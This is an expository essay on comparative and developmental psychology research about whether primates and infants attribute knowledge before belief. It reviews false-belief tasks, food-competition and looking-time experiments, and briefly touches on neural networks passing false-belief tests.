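# Attributing knowledge without belief: evidence from primates and young children, and what it means for crediting AI systems with beliefs

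## Knowledge, belief, and the difference between having and attributing them

Theory of mind is the capacity to represent the mental states of others and to use them to predict or explain their behavior, or to learn from them. Psychologists have studied it in apes, monkeys and children for almost fifty years, and for most of that time they have focused mainly on whether their subjects can represent beliefs. Some psychologists and philosophers now think this emphasis was wrong. They hold that apes, monkeys and young children can represent what someone else knows before they can represent what someone else believes, or without ever doing so. The claim sounds odd at first because people naturally suppose that anyone who knows something also believes it.

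Suppose a woman watches a banana go into the left-hand of two boxes and then leaves the room. While she is out, somebody moves the banana to the right-hand box. A chimpanzee on the other side of a wire mesh sees all of this. It is a fact that the banana is now in the right-hand box. The chimpanzee (the observer) knows this, but the woman (the agent) does not. She knew where the banana was when she left, and she stopped knowing when it was moved, although nothing in her had changed. She still believes, now falsely, that it is in the left-hand box, so she will look there if she comes back hungry.

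So far this only describes the scene. The chimpanzee uses theory of mind if it represents something about the woman's mind, such as that she believes the banana is on the left or that she does not know where it is. To represent someone else as being in a mental state is to attribute that state to them, which is different from being in the state oneself.

### How false belief became the test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked in the title of their article whether the chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests, thirty-second videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas. The bananas were too high, too far outside the cage, or behind a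 box, which in one tape was weighed down with cement blocks. They paused each tape near its end and gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. The trainer left the room while she chose. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's choices as attributing to the man both a purpose, getting the banana, and "knowledge or belief" about how to get it. The experiment could not distinguish knowledge from belief, but they worried more about other explanations. Perhaps Sarah was completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would do herself in the man's place. They found that her choices depended on who the man was, which counts against the second explanation. She chose the photograph of success eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice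 out of eight for a man she showed no affection for. As Premack and Woodruff recognised, this also suggests that she may have been picking what she would like to see happen, which would reveal little about what she took the man to know.

They planned to test the attribution of knowledge in particular. In one experiment then under way, Sarah would watch a man predict the colour of marbles as he drew them, sometimes from an opaque urn and sometimes from a transparent one, to see whether she could learn to tell when he was guessing and when he knew.

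Three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, replied in the same journal, and their replies turned the field towards belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) sets out the worry they shared. Suppose nobody moves the banana. The chimpanzee knows it is in the left-hand box, sees the hungry woman return, and expects her to go left. It may expect this because it has attributed knowledge to her, or because the banana is on the left and hungry people go where the food is. Whenever observer and agent share the same information, the observer can predict what the agent will do from its own view of the world, without attributing any mental state to her. A second difficulty was that true beliefs usually come with visible causes, such as watching food go into a container, and an animal could learn to link the visible cause with the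 behaviour.

A false belief removes the first difficulty, because the agent then acts on what she believes rather than on the facts. In Dennett's proposal, a chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key to a "banana locker" in one box, then watches another man, Sneaky Pete, move it to a second box. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs, it should expect the experimenter to look in the first box. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, similarly suggested changing some feature of the situation (a key or a box) while the chimpanzee is watching and the agent is not. He called belief about belief the "rock-bottom matter" and advised leaving the difference between knowing and guessing for later.

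Psychologists largely took that advice. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a version for children in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later into what became the standard form. A character called Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, but younger children tend to get it wrong. A false-belief task is any test in which the subject must predict that a misinformed agent will act on the false information.

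The false belief task is hard partly for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that the child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They conclude that passing is informative and that failing is much less so. A child who fails may still understand that beliefs can be false, and even a child who does not understand this may reason well about other mental states. This matters for the dispute about knowledge and belief because the case that apes or monkeys do not attribute belief has to rest mostly on failures.

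The 1978 argument was also about evidence. Dennett and the others gave a good reason to think that false belief makes a cleaner test, but that is no reason to think that belief is simpler to represent than knowledge, or that minds come to represent it first. Two minds can also differ without either holding a false belief. In the scene with the banana, the chimpanzee knows something that the woman does not, and an experimenter could just as well arrange for the woman to know something that the chimpanzee does not.

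### What counts as knowledge

*Knowledge before belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) is the main statement of the case for knowledge. It reviews work on primates, children, adults and clinical patients. Phillips and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected knowledge, and Jonathan Phillips gave a rough measure of this. In January 2018 he searched Google Scholar for theory of mind papers that mentioned tests of belief and got 7,930 results. The matching search for tests of knowledge or ignorance returned 897.

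To test whether an ape attributes knowledge rather than something similar, such as seeing, researchers need criteria that distinguish them. Phillips and colleagues start from what people ordinarily mean by "know" and rely on four features.

Knowledge is factive, meaning that a person can know only what is true, whereas a person can believe something false. When observers attribute knowledge to others, they are limited by what they themselves take to be true. Someone who thinks the moon landings happened can say that Bob believes they were faked, but cannot say without contradiction that Bob knows they were faked.

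Knowledge is also more than true belief, since a lucky guess can be right without being knowledge. The traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, adds a third condition, that the belief must be justified. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases where all three conditions hold and knowledge still seems to be missing. Phillips and colleagues give an example of this type. John puts his house key in his jacket pocket, and it falls out at once without his noticing. The other pocket contains another house key, which he has forgotten. John's belief that there is a house key in his pocket is true, and he has good reason to hold it. But it seems wrong to say that he knows it, because the key that makes him right has nothing to do with why he believes it. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the analysis, and none has won wide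 acceptance.

The third feature is that others can know things you do not. You can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing yourself. Phillips and colleagues call your position egocentric ignorance. It is consistent with factivity, because you can accept that Suzy has the true answer even if you do not know what it is.

Finally, knowledge can come from different senses or from inference. The woman might know where the banana is because she saw it, heard it drop, felt for it in the dark, or worked it out from the other box being empty. An observer who attributes knowledge must therefore track more than where people look.

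Small changes to the scene with the banana produce most of the cases that experimenters need.

| What happens | Does the woman know where the banana is? | What does she believe? | Does the chimpanzee know where it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banana moves from left to right while she watches | Yes | That it is on the right, which is true | Yes |
| The banana moves from left to right while she is out | No | That it is on the left, which is false | Yes |
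| While she is out, somebody takes the banana from the left-hand box and puts it back | Arguably not, since she is right by luck | That it is on the left, which is true | Yes |
| She sees which box the banana goes into, and a screen blocks the chimpanzee's view | Yes | That it is where she saw it go, which is true | No |

The third row is the one readers might dispute. Phillips and colleagues treat it as a true belief that falls short of knowledge, similar to Gettier's cases. Readers who feel that the woman knew all along where the banana was will conclude less from experiments that use this case.

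### Two views of how people attribute knowledge

There are two broad accounts of what goes on when someone attributes knowledge. On the account more familiar to philosophers, the observer gets there by way of belief. To judge whether John knows that his keys are in his pocket, one works out where John believes they are, and then checks whether the belief is true and meets whatever further conditions knowledge requires. On the rival account a separate and simpler process delivers a representation of what John knows, and belief does not figure in it at all. (Epistemologists have a parallel dispute about knowledge itself, in which defenders of the knowledge-first view hold that nobody should analyse it in terms of belief.)

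Phillips and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to conflate when they call one capacity "more basic" than another. One is whether attributing knowledge comes earlier than attributing belief, in evolution, in childhood, or in the fraction of a second that an adult takes to judge. The other is whether the later capacity depends on the earlier one. They favour the view that attributing knowledge comes first, and they deny that it depends on attributing belief. They leave open whether attributing belief depends on attributing knowledge or the two capacities are independent.

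They also offer an argument for their view that needs no experiments, though it seems weak taken alone. An observer can represent John as believing that his keys are in his car, in his shoe or in Timbuktu, but can represent him as knowing only what the observer takes to be true. Since the range is so much narrower, perhaps the representation is simpler. But a narrower range doesn't always make for a simpler task. There are fewer prime numbers than whole numbers up to any limit, yet it is harder to tell whether a number is prime than whether it is whole. Somebody who thinks that attributing knowledge means attributing a belief and then running further checks can also explain the narrower range, since the checks would rule out some of the beliefs.

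So the question is empirical. An animal or child that can attribute knowledge but not belief would refute the claim that attributing knowledge always begins with attributing a belief. But it is hard to show that an animal or child can't attribute belief, because it could fail a false-belief task for many other reasons.

Phillips and colleagues argue that the capacity to attribute knowledge is more basic than the capacity to attribute belief, since it appears in primates more distantly related to humans, earlier in childhood, and faster and more automatically in adults. They say that what these subjects attribute has the four features above, so it is knowledge and not just seeing or true belief. They also argue that a primary function of attributing knowledge is to guide learning from others about the world, which would explain why it is tied so closely to the facts. In their abstract, they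 write that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, but in the body of the article they call the evidence on whether great apes attribute belief mixed, and deny it outright only for monkeys.

### Having a belief and attributing one

Apes could have beliefs even if they do not attribute beliefs to others. Suppose a chimpanzee is in the woman's place. It watches the banana go into the left-hand box, wanders off while somebody moves the banana, then comes back and reaches into the left-hand box. The ordinary explanation is that it thought the banana was still there. That explanation credits the chimpanzee with a false belief, but not with any idea of what a belief is or with ever having thought about anyone else's.

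This distinction is an old one in the literature. Premack and Woodruff separated what a subject knows about the world from what it knows about someone else's knowledge. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, a later commentary on deception among animals, Bennett first asked whether any nonhuman animals have thoughts, and then whether any have thoughts about thoughts. A person can readily grant the first and still doubt the second. For example, the philosopher Alex Byrne argues in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception* that all perception involves belief, even in lizards and bees. If he is right, bees have beliefs, but that alone is no reason to think they attribute beliefs to other bees.

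Dennett, Bennett and Harman wanted the observer's mind and the agent's mind to differ, partly to separate attributing a mental state from having one. If both animals know where the food is, behaviour that looks like evidence of attributing knowledge may only be evidence of having it. The same distinction applies to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions simple artificial neural networks that have passed some of the more demanding nonverbal tests of false-belief attribution. Such a result bears on whether the network represents what another agent believes. Whether the network has beliefs of its own is a separate question, unless some philosophers are right that nothing can have a belief without understanding what belief is.

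A related mistake is to infer the nature of mental states from the order in which minds come to attribute them. Children recognise water years before they hear of hydrogen, even though water contains hydrogen. If an ape attributed knowledge but never belief, this would show that it is possible to identify knowers without thinking about belief, but would not by itself show that anyone can know something without believing it.

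## Tracking what others know: apes, monkeys and infants

Until about 2000, most experiments suggested that chimpanzees understood little of what others see or know. In one test, they begged from a person with a bucket over his head about as often as from a person who could see them. In another, they could ask either of two people for hidden food, but only one of the two had seen where it was hidden. One group of chimpanzees learned to prefer that person, but only after scores of trials with feedback after each one, and a second group did not show the same preference.

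### Competing for food

The psychologist Brian Hare and his colleagues suspected that the tests were at fault. Chimpanzees compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, and most of them probably never meet anyone who points such food out to them. So in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* ("conspecifics" are members of the same species), Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) made chimpanzees compete for food. They put a dominant and a subordinate animal on opposite sides of a room where a person laid out two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly everything they could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one both animals could see. They might have watched where the dominant was heading and gone the other way. To rule this out, the experimenters gave subordinates a small head start, so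 that they had to choose before the dominant came in.

Knowledge outlasts seeing, so the next experiment looked at what a rival had seen a little earlier rather than what it could see now. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested nine subordinates in 33 pairings with dominant groupmates. An experimenter placed one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags. The subordinate watched the whole procedure and could also see whether the dominant was watching. When she came to choose, she saw the same two bags, with fruit on her side of one, and a closed door across the room. The conditions differed only in what the dominant had seen. An uninformed dominant had been behind a closed door while the fruit was placed. A misinformed dominant had watched the fruit go behind one bag, but the dominant's door had closed before the experimenter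 moved it to the other. In the control conditions, the dominant saw everything.

Eight of the nine subordinates got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed than when she had watched the hiding, and eight of nine got more when she was misinformed than when she had watched the move. They did no better in later sessions, so they probably did not learn this behavior during the experiment.

Perhaps the dominants looked threatening while they watched the fruit, and subordinates stayed timid afterwards. But misinformed dominants had watched the fruit too, and subordinates still took it from them. Success against a misinformed rival does not require attributing a false belief to her, since it is enough to register that she does not know where the fruit is now. (Chimpanzees told knowing rivals from ignorant ones but failed with false beliefs in a similar competition by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello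 (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*.)

In a further test, a dominant always watched the fruit being hidden. During the ninety-second wait that followed, the experimenters sometimes replaced her with another dominant who had been out of the area. Subordinates got more fruit when competing against the newcomer. Since the fruit was hidden the same way each time, the subordinates cannot have been reacting to the hiding alone and must have kept track of which dominant had been there.

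One experiment in the series failed. Subordinates choosing between two pieces of fruit showed no preference, even though the dominant had seen only one of them being placed. Hare and colleagues blame the set-up, because eight of the ten dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached, so what they had seen no longer mattered. This explanation is plausible but after the fact, and they admit that a valid version with two pieces still had to be designed. Other researchers' food competitions also gave conflicting results. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, suggest that the layout of the space affects how intensely chimpanzees compete, and that some layouts let a chimpanzee do well without considering what its rival sees.

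### Stealing from people

Rhesus macaques are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are. In *Rhesus Monkeys Attribute Perceptions to Others*, Flombaum and Santos (2005) gave macaques on Cayo Santiago, in Puerto Rico, the chance to steal grapes. According to the Yale Daily News, two identically dressed experimenters stood at equal distances from a monkey, each with a grape in front of him. Only one could see his grape, because the other had turned away or had a barrier in front of his eyes. Over six experiments of this kind, the monkeys tended to steal from the one who could not see his grape.

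Daniel Povinelli, who had run many of the discouraging experiments with chimpanzees, objected in Science News' *Monkey See, Monkey Think* that macaques treat a direct stare as a threat and may just have been avoiding the experimenter's eyes. Flombaum replied that in one of the experiments neither person faced the monkey. One faced the grapes and the other faced the opposite way, and the monkeys still stole from the person looking away from the food.

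Santos, Nissen and Ferrugia (2006), in *Rhesus monkeys, Macaca mulatta, know what others can and cannot hear*, ran a similar test for hearing. A person stood behind two boxes with his head and body turned away. Both lids had bells, but the bells on one had no ringers. The monkeys preferred to steal from the silent box.

These monkeys were responding to what a person could see or hear at that moment. To test whether monkeys also consider what someone saw earlier, researchers measure how long they look at an event, treating longer looking as a sign that it was unexpected. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested 59 rhesus macaques and 36 Barbary macaques. A person watched a fruit move across a small stage into one of two boxes, then reached into a box. The monkeys looked for an average of 4.00 seconds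 when she reached into the empty box and 2.89 seconds when she reached into the one with the fruit. About 63% of the rhesus macaques and 77% of the Barbary macaques looked longer at the reach into the empty box, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Every monkey saw the events in the same order, which suits a comparison between individuals, but the order could account for some of the difference in looking time.

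On its own, this result has the weakness that Dennett, Bennett and Harman identified in 1978. The monkey also knows where the fruit is, so it could predict the reach without attributing knowledge to the person. To count as evidence that monkeys attribute knowledge, the result must be combined with another finding, cited by Phillips and colleagues, that monkeys do not seem to expect the person to reach to either place when the fruit has moved while the person was looking away.

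### Six-month-old infants

The infant experiments are stronger here because the infant and the agent have different information. Six-month-olds who watch someone reach for one of two objects usually assume that she prefers it and will reach for it again. In an experiment by Luo and Johnson (2009), which Phillips and colleagues describe, something blocked the person's view of the other object while she reached. The infants then formed no expectation about her next reach. This makes sense if they took account of what she knew, since reaching for the only object she is aware of doesn't show that she prefers it.

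Vouloumanos and colleagues (2014) showed six-month-olds a communicator who preferred one of two objects and an addressee who could later hand her one. If the addressee had been present when she showed her preference, infants expected him to hand her the object she liked. If he had been absent, they had no particular expectation unless she spoke to him. So infants treated the addressee as informed if he had either seen her show her preference or heard her speak.

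### Knowledge, or only seeing?

In much of this evidence, the subjects could be representing only what others see or have seen. In 2001, Hare and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks and explained that in their experiments it meant what a groupmate had just seen. Phillips and colleagues go further and say that the subjects represent knowledge. Whether they are right depends on how these subjects treat what others learn by hearing or inference, and on how they handle egocentric ignorance.

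#### Other senses

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) had chimpanzees compete with a person in a booth, who had food on either side of her and could pull it out of reach. The chimpanzees could approach unseen, but then had to reach through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one. They preferred the opaque tunnel. They also preferred a silent way of getting food to a noisy one.

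Phillips and colleagues conclude from this, together with the macaques and the bells, that primates draw the same conclusions about others' knowledge from sound as from sight. That seems too quick, because a chimpanzee that avoids making a noise understands, at most, that the noise would give it away. It may not understand that someone who hears food fall can know where it is. In a direct test, chimpanzees competing for food took no account of whether a rival had heard it being hidden. They had not missed the cue, since they could use the noise to find the food themselves.

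Children provide better evidence. Träuble and colleagues (2010) showed fifteen-month-olds a person who had her back to a ball but adjusted a ramp by hand, making the ball roll to a new place. The infants treated her as knowing where it was, just as they did when she had watched it roll. Children aged three to five even attribute too much knowledge, assuming that someone who has only touched an object also knows its colour. They might make this mistake if they record only that the person knows about the object, but should not if they keep separate records of what the person has seen and felt.

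#### Inference

Schmelz, Call and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees know that others make inferences*, put a single piece of food under one of two boards on a table. The board over the food lay at a slant and the other lay flat, and chimpanzees searching for the food chose the slanted one. When two chimpanzees took turns, the one that chose second tended to avoid the slanted board, presumably because it expected its competitor to have worked out where the food was and taken it.

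No one had seen the food under the board, so the chimpanzee cannot have been relying on what its competitor had seen there. But it may have expected its competitor to choose the slanted board because it would have done so itself, without considering how others reach their conclusions. Premack and Woodruff had the same worry about Sarah. Phillips and colleagues also cite Drayton and Santos (2018) as evidence that macaques attribute knowledge gained by inference.

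#### Knowing what the observer does not

The most telling test involves egocentric ignorance, where the subject lacks knowledge that someone else has. In *A competitive nonverbal false belief task for children and apes*, Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested chimpanzees and bonobos against a human competitor. The competitor saw which of two containers the food went into. The ape could see that she saw this, but could not see which container held the food. The experimenter then switched the containers while both watched, and the competitor reached for one. The apes strongly preferred the container she reached for, as if they took her to know where the food was.

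In a control condition, the experimenters showed the apes directly that the food was in the other container, and the apes then ignored the competitor's reach. So they weren't blindly following her hand, but they may still have followed it when they had no better information about where the food was.

In the false-belief version of the task, the competitor left the room or turned around while the experimenter switched the containers, so she later reached for the wrong one. Children with an average age of five worked out that the food must be in the other container. The apes did not, although when the competitor had left the room they looked at the other container more often than in the control trials. Krachun and colleagues suggest this may reflect an implicit or uncertain understanding. An ape that tracks knowledge but cannot attribute false beliefs should still trust the competitor less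 in this condition, because she did not see the switch and no longer knows where the food is. If apes still follow her hand when she has missed the switch, their success in the original condition is weak evidence that they attribute knowledge.

Infants are given a simpler version of the task. Behne and colleagues (2012) had an experimenter hide an object in one of two boxes so that one-year-olds could not tell which, and then point to one. The infants searched there, but this too could be a habit of following points. Such a habit is a harder way to explain what Begus and Southgate (2012) found. Sixteen-month-olds point at things to ask about them, and whether they did so depended on how competent the person with them had shown herself to be. The infants took account of whether the person was likely to have an answer, which is better evidence of egocentric ignorance than anything yet found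 in apes.

### Doing without mental states

Povinelli's objection about staring is a behaviour-rule explanation, on which animals pass these tests through learned links between cues and actions, without representing mental states. A subordinate chimpanzee might follow a rule such as "leave food alone if this dominant was facing it when it arrived". This rule would explain most of the 2001 results, including those with the replaced rival. Knowledge can't be observed directly, so an animal that attributes it must rely on something it can observe. A critic can always propose that the animal goes straight from that observation to the action.

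Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that each new result requires a new rule, and that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. Call (2001) compares this with physical problems, where good evidence shows that animals rely on knowledge of how things work and not just on cues. If they do so with objects, it is not far-fetched to suppose they also do so with each other.

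A better answer is an experiment in which the cues are the same. Researchers gave infants a blindfold to try on, either an opaque one or a trick one they could see through. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold followed her gaze less. Karg and colleagues (2015) adapted the idea for chimpanzees, using screens that looked identical from the outside, one of which the chimpanzees had learned they could see through. When competing for food, the chimpanzees tried to steal from behind the opaque screen. The competitor looked the same in both cases, so the chimpanzees must have used their own experience of looking through the screens. They failed a version that measured whether they followed a person's gaze. Their success in the food competition counts strongly against explanations based on simple rules, but it concerns what others see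 rather than what they know.

A subtler objection grants that these subjects keep track of who has had access to what, but denies that this involves representing a mental state. To attribute a false belief, an observer has to represent something she takes to be false and assign it to someone else, while keeping it separate from her own picture of the world. Knowledge is factive, so to attribute it she needs only her own picture and a record of which parts of it the other agent has come into contact with. Hare and colleagues describe a strategy of this kind, in which a chimpanzee thinks back to the hiding of the food and acts as if its competitor were looking at the scene now. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others in terms of perceptions and goals, not beliefs and desires. *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance* (Horschler and colleagues,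 2019) tests a proposal that monkeys form simple "awareness relations" between agents and facts.

The natural reply appeals to egocentric ignorance. An infant who does not know which box holds the toy cannot take a location she knows and mark it as known to the adult too. She has to represent the adult as knowing something she doesn't, which looks much more like representing a state of mind. The evidence above supports this reply fairly well for infants but only weakly for apes.

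It is also unclear how much the objection weakens the case that apes attribute knowledge. Suppose a chimpanzee represents its rival as connected to the fact that the fruit is behind the left-hand bag. It represents this connection as lasting after the rival stops looking, as belonging only to her, and as affecting what she will do. Such a connection is a large part of what people ordinarily mean when they say that she knows where the fruit is. Anyone who still denies that it is a mental state seems to assume that mental states must be like beliefs, which is the assumption in dispute.

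### Finding good informants

Because attributing knowledge appears so early, it is natural to ask what it is for. Phillips and colleagues point out that it is oddly designed for predicting what others will do, which is its most obvious purpose. It does not help when someone is mistaken or right by luck, although people often act on mistaken and lucky beliefs. It also helps little when the other person knows more than you do. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes and you do not know which. Knowing that Suzy knows where it is will not tell you where she will look.

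Attributing knowledge to others helps us decide whom to ask. The philosopher Edward Craig argued in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good sources of information, and Phillips and colleagues extend the idea to animals and infants. This purpose makes sense of the features of knowledge that are awkward for prediction, because someone who wants to find a ball should ignore people who are mistaken or merely lucky and seek out people who know what she does not. Phillips and colleagues also see a trace of this in language, since we say that Suzy knows where the ball is but never that she "believes where" it is. Infants do seem to choose whom to learn from. With an unfamiliar toy, for example, they look to the experimenter for information rather than to their mother.

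This account suits human children better than it suits apes. In the food competitions, the subordinate already knew where the fruit was and used what her rival had seen to predict his behavior, not to learn from him. The old test with two people, only one of whom had watched the food being hidden, comes closest to asking chimpanzees to choose an informant, and they did badly at it. In one control condition of the experiments of 2000, the dominant could see the food and the subordinate could not. Subordinates could have used the dominant as an informant, but they searched at random. Chimpanzees may not expect anyone to help them find food, as Hare and colleagues argue about the tests with humans. If so, they must learn from others mostly by watching animals that are not trying to teach them. Phillips and colleagues do cite capuchin monkeys, which learn foraging techniques from others in a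 way that is sensitive to who knows more, but they accept that animals can learn from each other without representing knowledge.

Apes might also share information with partners who lack it. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) found that bonobos pointed to the cup with the treat more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. However, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, a published reply, reports that considerably larger samples of apes did not adjust their communication in this way.

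Some commentators on Phillips and colleagues' article doubt that existing experiments can test the learning account. In ordinary life, people are often unsure what they or others know, whereas in most of these experiments it is clear who saw the food. Other commentators hold that humans accumulate culture because they can represent beliefs. Phillips and colleagues answer that children do most of their essential learning in infancy and early childhood, ages at which there is robust evidence that they can represent knowledge but much less evidence that they can represent belief.

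## False belief in apes and monkeys

Apes and monkeys can show that attributing knowledge does not require attributing belief, but only if they do not attribute beliefs. Experiments long suggested that they do not, but since 2016 apes have passed several false-belief tests and a few macaques have passed one, so researchers now disagree about which results to trust.

### Failures in competition and in looking time

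The most informative failure comes from the two studies in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, in which chimpanzees and six-year-old children each competed against a member of their own species. The children took account of whether a rival was ignorant or misinformed, while the chimpanzees took account only of ignorance. Because the chimpanzees responded to ignorance, they must have understood the competition and cared about winning it. The children's success shows that a player who understands false belief can use that understanding in this competition.

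A misinformed rival demands more of a player than an ignorant one. The player only has to register that an ignorant rival lacks the information, but it has to work out where a misinformed rival will go and what that leaves for itself. A chimpanzee might represent the rival's false belief correctly and still fail to use it when choosing. The apes that competed against a mistaken human in Krachun and colleagues' experiment may have had the same trouble.

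With monkeys, researchers have mostly measured looking time, which doesn't require the animal to choose. Marticorena, Ruiz and colleagues (2011) tested rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago for *Monkeys represent others’ knowledge but not their beliefs*. Royka, Horschler and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*. A person watches food go into one of two boxes. A screen then blocks her view while the food moves to the other box, and when the screen drops she reaches into one of the boxes. A monkey that attributes a false belief to her should look longer if she reaches into the box that holds the food, because she has no reason to expect it there. The macaques looked equally long whichever box she reached into. They did form expectations about where a person would reach if she had seen everything, so Marticorena and colleagues credit them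 with representing knowledge.

Martin and Santos (2013), in *The Origins of Belief Representation*, considered whether many false-belief tasks demand too much executive function, the abilities used to hold information in mind and suppress a tempting response. Human infants pass some tests that make few such demands, and several researchers conclude that humans have a "core" system that represents beliefs automatically from early in life. Martin and Santos looked for this system in monkeys and found that monkeys did not automatically represent others' beliefs.

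Small samples do not seem to explain these failures. Royka and colleagues tested 148 macaques with a man who had missed the last movement of an apple. The monkeys did not look longer when he reached into the box where the apple was than when he reached into the box where he had last seen it. A revised version with another 121 monkeys also gave no sign that they predicted what a mistaken man would do. A further 150 monkeys did form expectations about the man's reach when he watched every movement, so the failures were not simply due to a confusing apparatus.

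### Looking ahead of a mistaken actor

Another method, anticipatory looking, records where a subject looks before an agent acts, as a sign of what the subject expects the agent to do. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues used it with great apes in 2016. They showed films to 40 animals, as The Scientist's *Apes Seem Capable of Inferring Others’ Thoughts* reported, and made them dramatic to keep the apes' attention. In one film, an ape-like character called Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. After the man leaves, Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and carries it off. The man returns and approaches midway between the boxes, so his path does not show which one he will search. The apes tended to look at the box where he had last seen the object, although they knew it was no longer there.

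It matters that Kong carries the object off, because if it were still in the second box, an ape might look there out of desire for the object. Removing it also helps to separate false belief from ignorance. With both boxes empty, an ape that registers only that the man does not know what happened has no reason to expect him at one box rather than the other.

In another version, the man is still watching when Kong moves the object but leaves before Kong carries it off, so he should search the second box. An ape that followed a crude strategy could get one version right but not both.

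| What the ape does | Man misses the move | Man sees the move |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the first hiding place | Right | Wrong |
| Looks at the last hiding place | Wrong | Right |
| Looks where the man last saw the object | Right | Right |
| Looks where it takes the man to believe the object is | Right | Right |

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might be responding to features of the films that have nothing to do with minds, such as movements that draw attention or interfere with memory. She calls this "submentalizing". Krupenye and colleagues ran a control experiment with inanimate figures and concluded that such cues could not explain the result.

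The explanation in the third row of the table is harder to dismiss. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had already argued that human infants could pass these tests by using the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. The rule might be innate or learned, and an ape could apply it without understanding that the man has beliefs that might be false.

Apes have also passed a test that involves acting and not just looking. David Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, adapted a test designed for infants. A man puts an object in one box, and somebody moves it to another, either while he is watching or while he is away. He then struggles to open the now-empty first box. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the object, and the helpful thing is to open the other box. If he saw it, he presumably has some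 other reason for wanting the empty box open. The apes as a group helped differently in the two cases. But an ape might do this without attributing a false belief, by registering that the man wants the object and does not know where it is, and opening the box that holds it. The test is therefore weaker evidence than the films, although it measures something the apes chose to do.

### Barriers that look alike

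*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined the false-belief film with the kind of test Karg and colleagues had run with identical-looking screens, to address the behaviour-rule explanation. It used two white cloth barriers that looked the same from a distance, but one was opaque and the other was see-through up close. An experimenter placed one of the barriers in front of each ape and spent about five minutes showing the ape objects and food beside the barrier and then behind it. The next day, each ape had a short reminder and watched a film.

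All the apes watched the same film, in which the man sees Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, then hurries behind a white barrier with his legs showing underneath. Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. An ape that has seen through the barrier should think the man watched this and knows the object is gone, so it has no reason to expect him to search either box. An ape that has experienced the opaque barrier should expect him to search the first box. If apes only read the man's behaviour, both groups should look at the same place, because they see him do the same things.

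Kano and colleagues tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). Seventeen looked at neither box during the six-second scoring period, which left 13 in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group. The researchers scored each ape by subtracting the time it spent looking at the second box from the time it spent looking at the first, then dividing by the total. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier favoured the first box, while those that had seen through the barrier favoured neither. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.033; if the barrier made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time).

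The apes' first looks did not show the same pattern. In the opaque group, seven apes looked first at the correct box and six at the other, as would be expected from guessing. Kano and colleagues reply that total looking time has given more consistent results with humans too, perhaps because it allows more time for a prediction to form. That is reasonable, but an ape that had predicted where the man would search might be expected to look at that box first.

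The researchers also changed their plans during the study. They first meant to test each ape with both kinds of barrier, but one chimpanzee was afraid of the black barriers they began with, and the black see-through version was hard to see through. They switched to white barriers and analysed only the trials that used them. The apes that had also met the black barriers behaved no differently from the rest, which is reassuring. Even so, the result rests on 30 animals and a modest effect, so it needs replication more than most results do.

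The experiment by Kano and colleagues replicates part of the earlier one. Its opaque condition closely matches the 2016 film in which the man misses the move, and the bias remained when they excluded three apes that had seen that film. However, the same group ran both experiments, and most of the apes had taken part in 2016. A replication in another laboratory with new apes would be stronger evidence.

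If the result is sound, the original rule, that agents search where they last saw something, no longer explains it without some account of how the apes knew what the man could see. Defenders of behaviour rules can provide one by replacing seeing with an unobstructed line between an agent's eyes and an object. On this account, the ape already has a rule that agents search for an object where it was when they last had such a line to it, and it learns that a certain barrier blocks these lines, so it doesn't need to think about experience or belief.

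I find this reply less convincing than the simpler rule it replaces, because it requires the ape to learn something from its own experience of looking through the cloth and then apply it to someone else on film.

 

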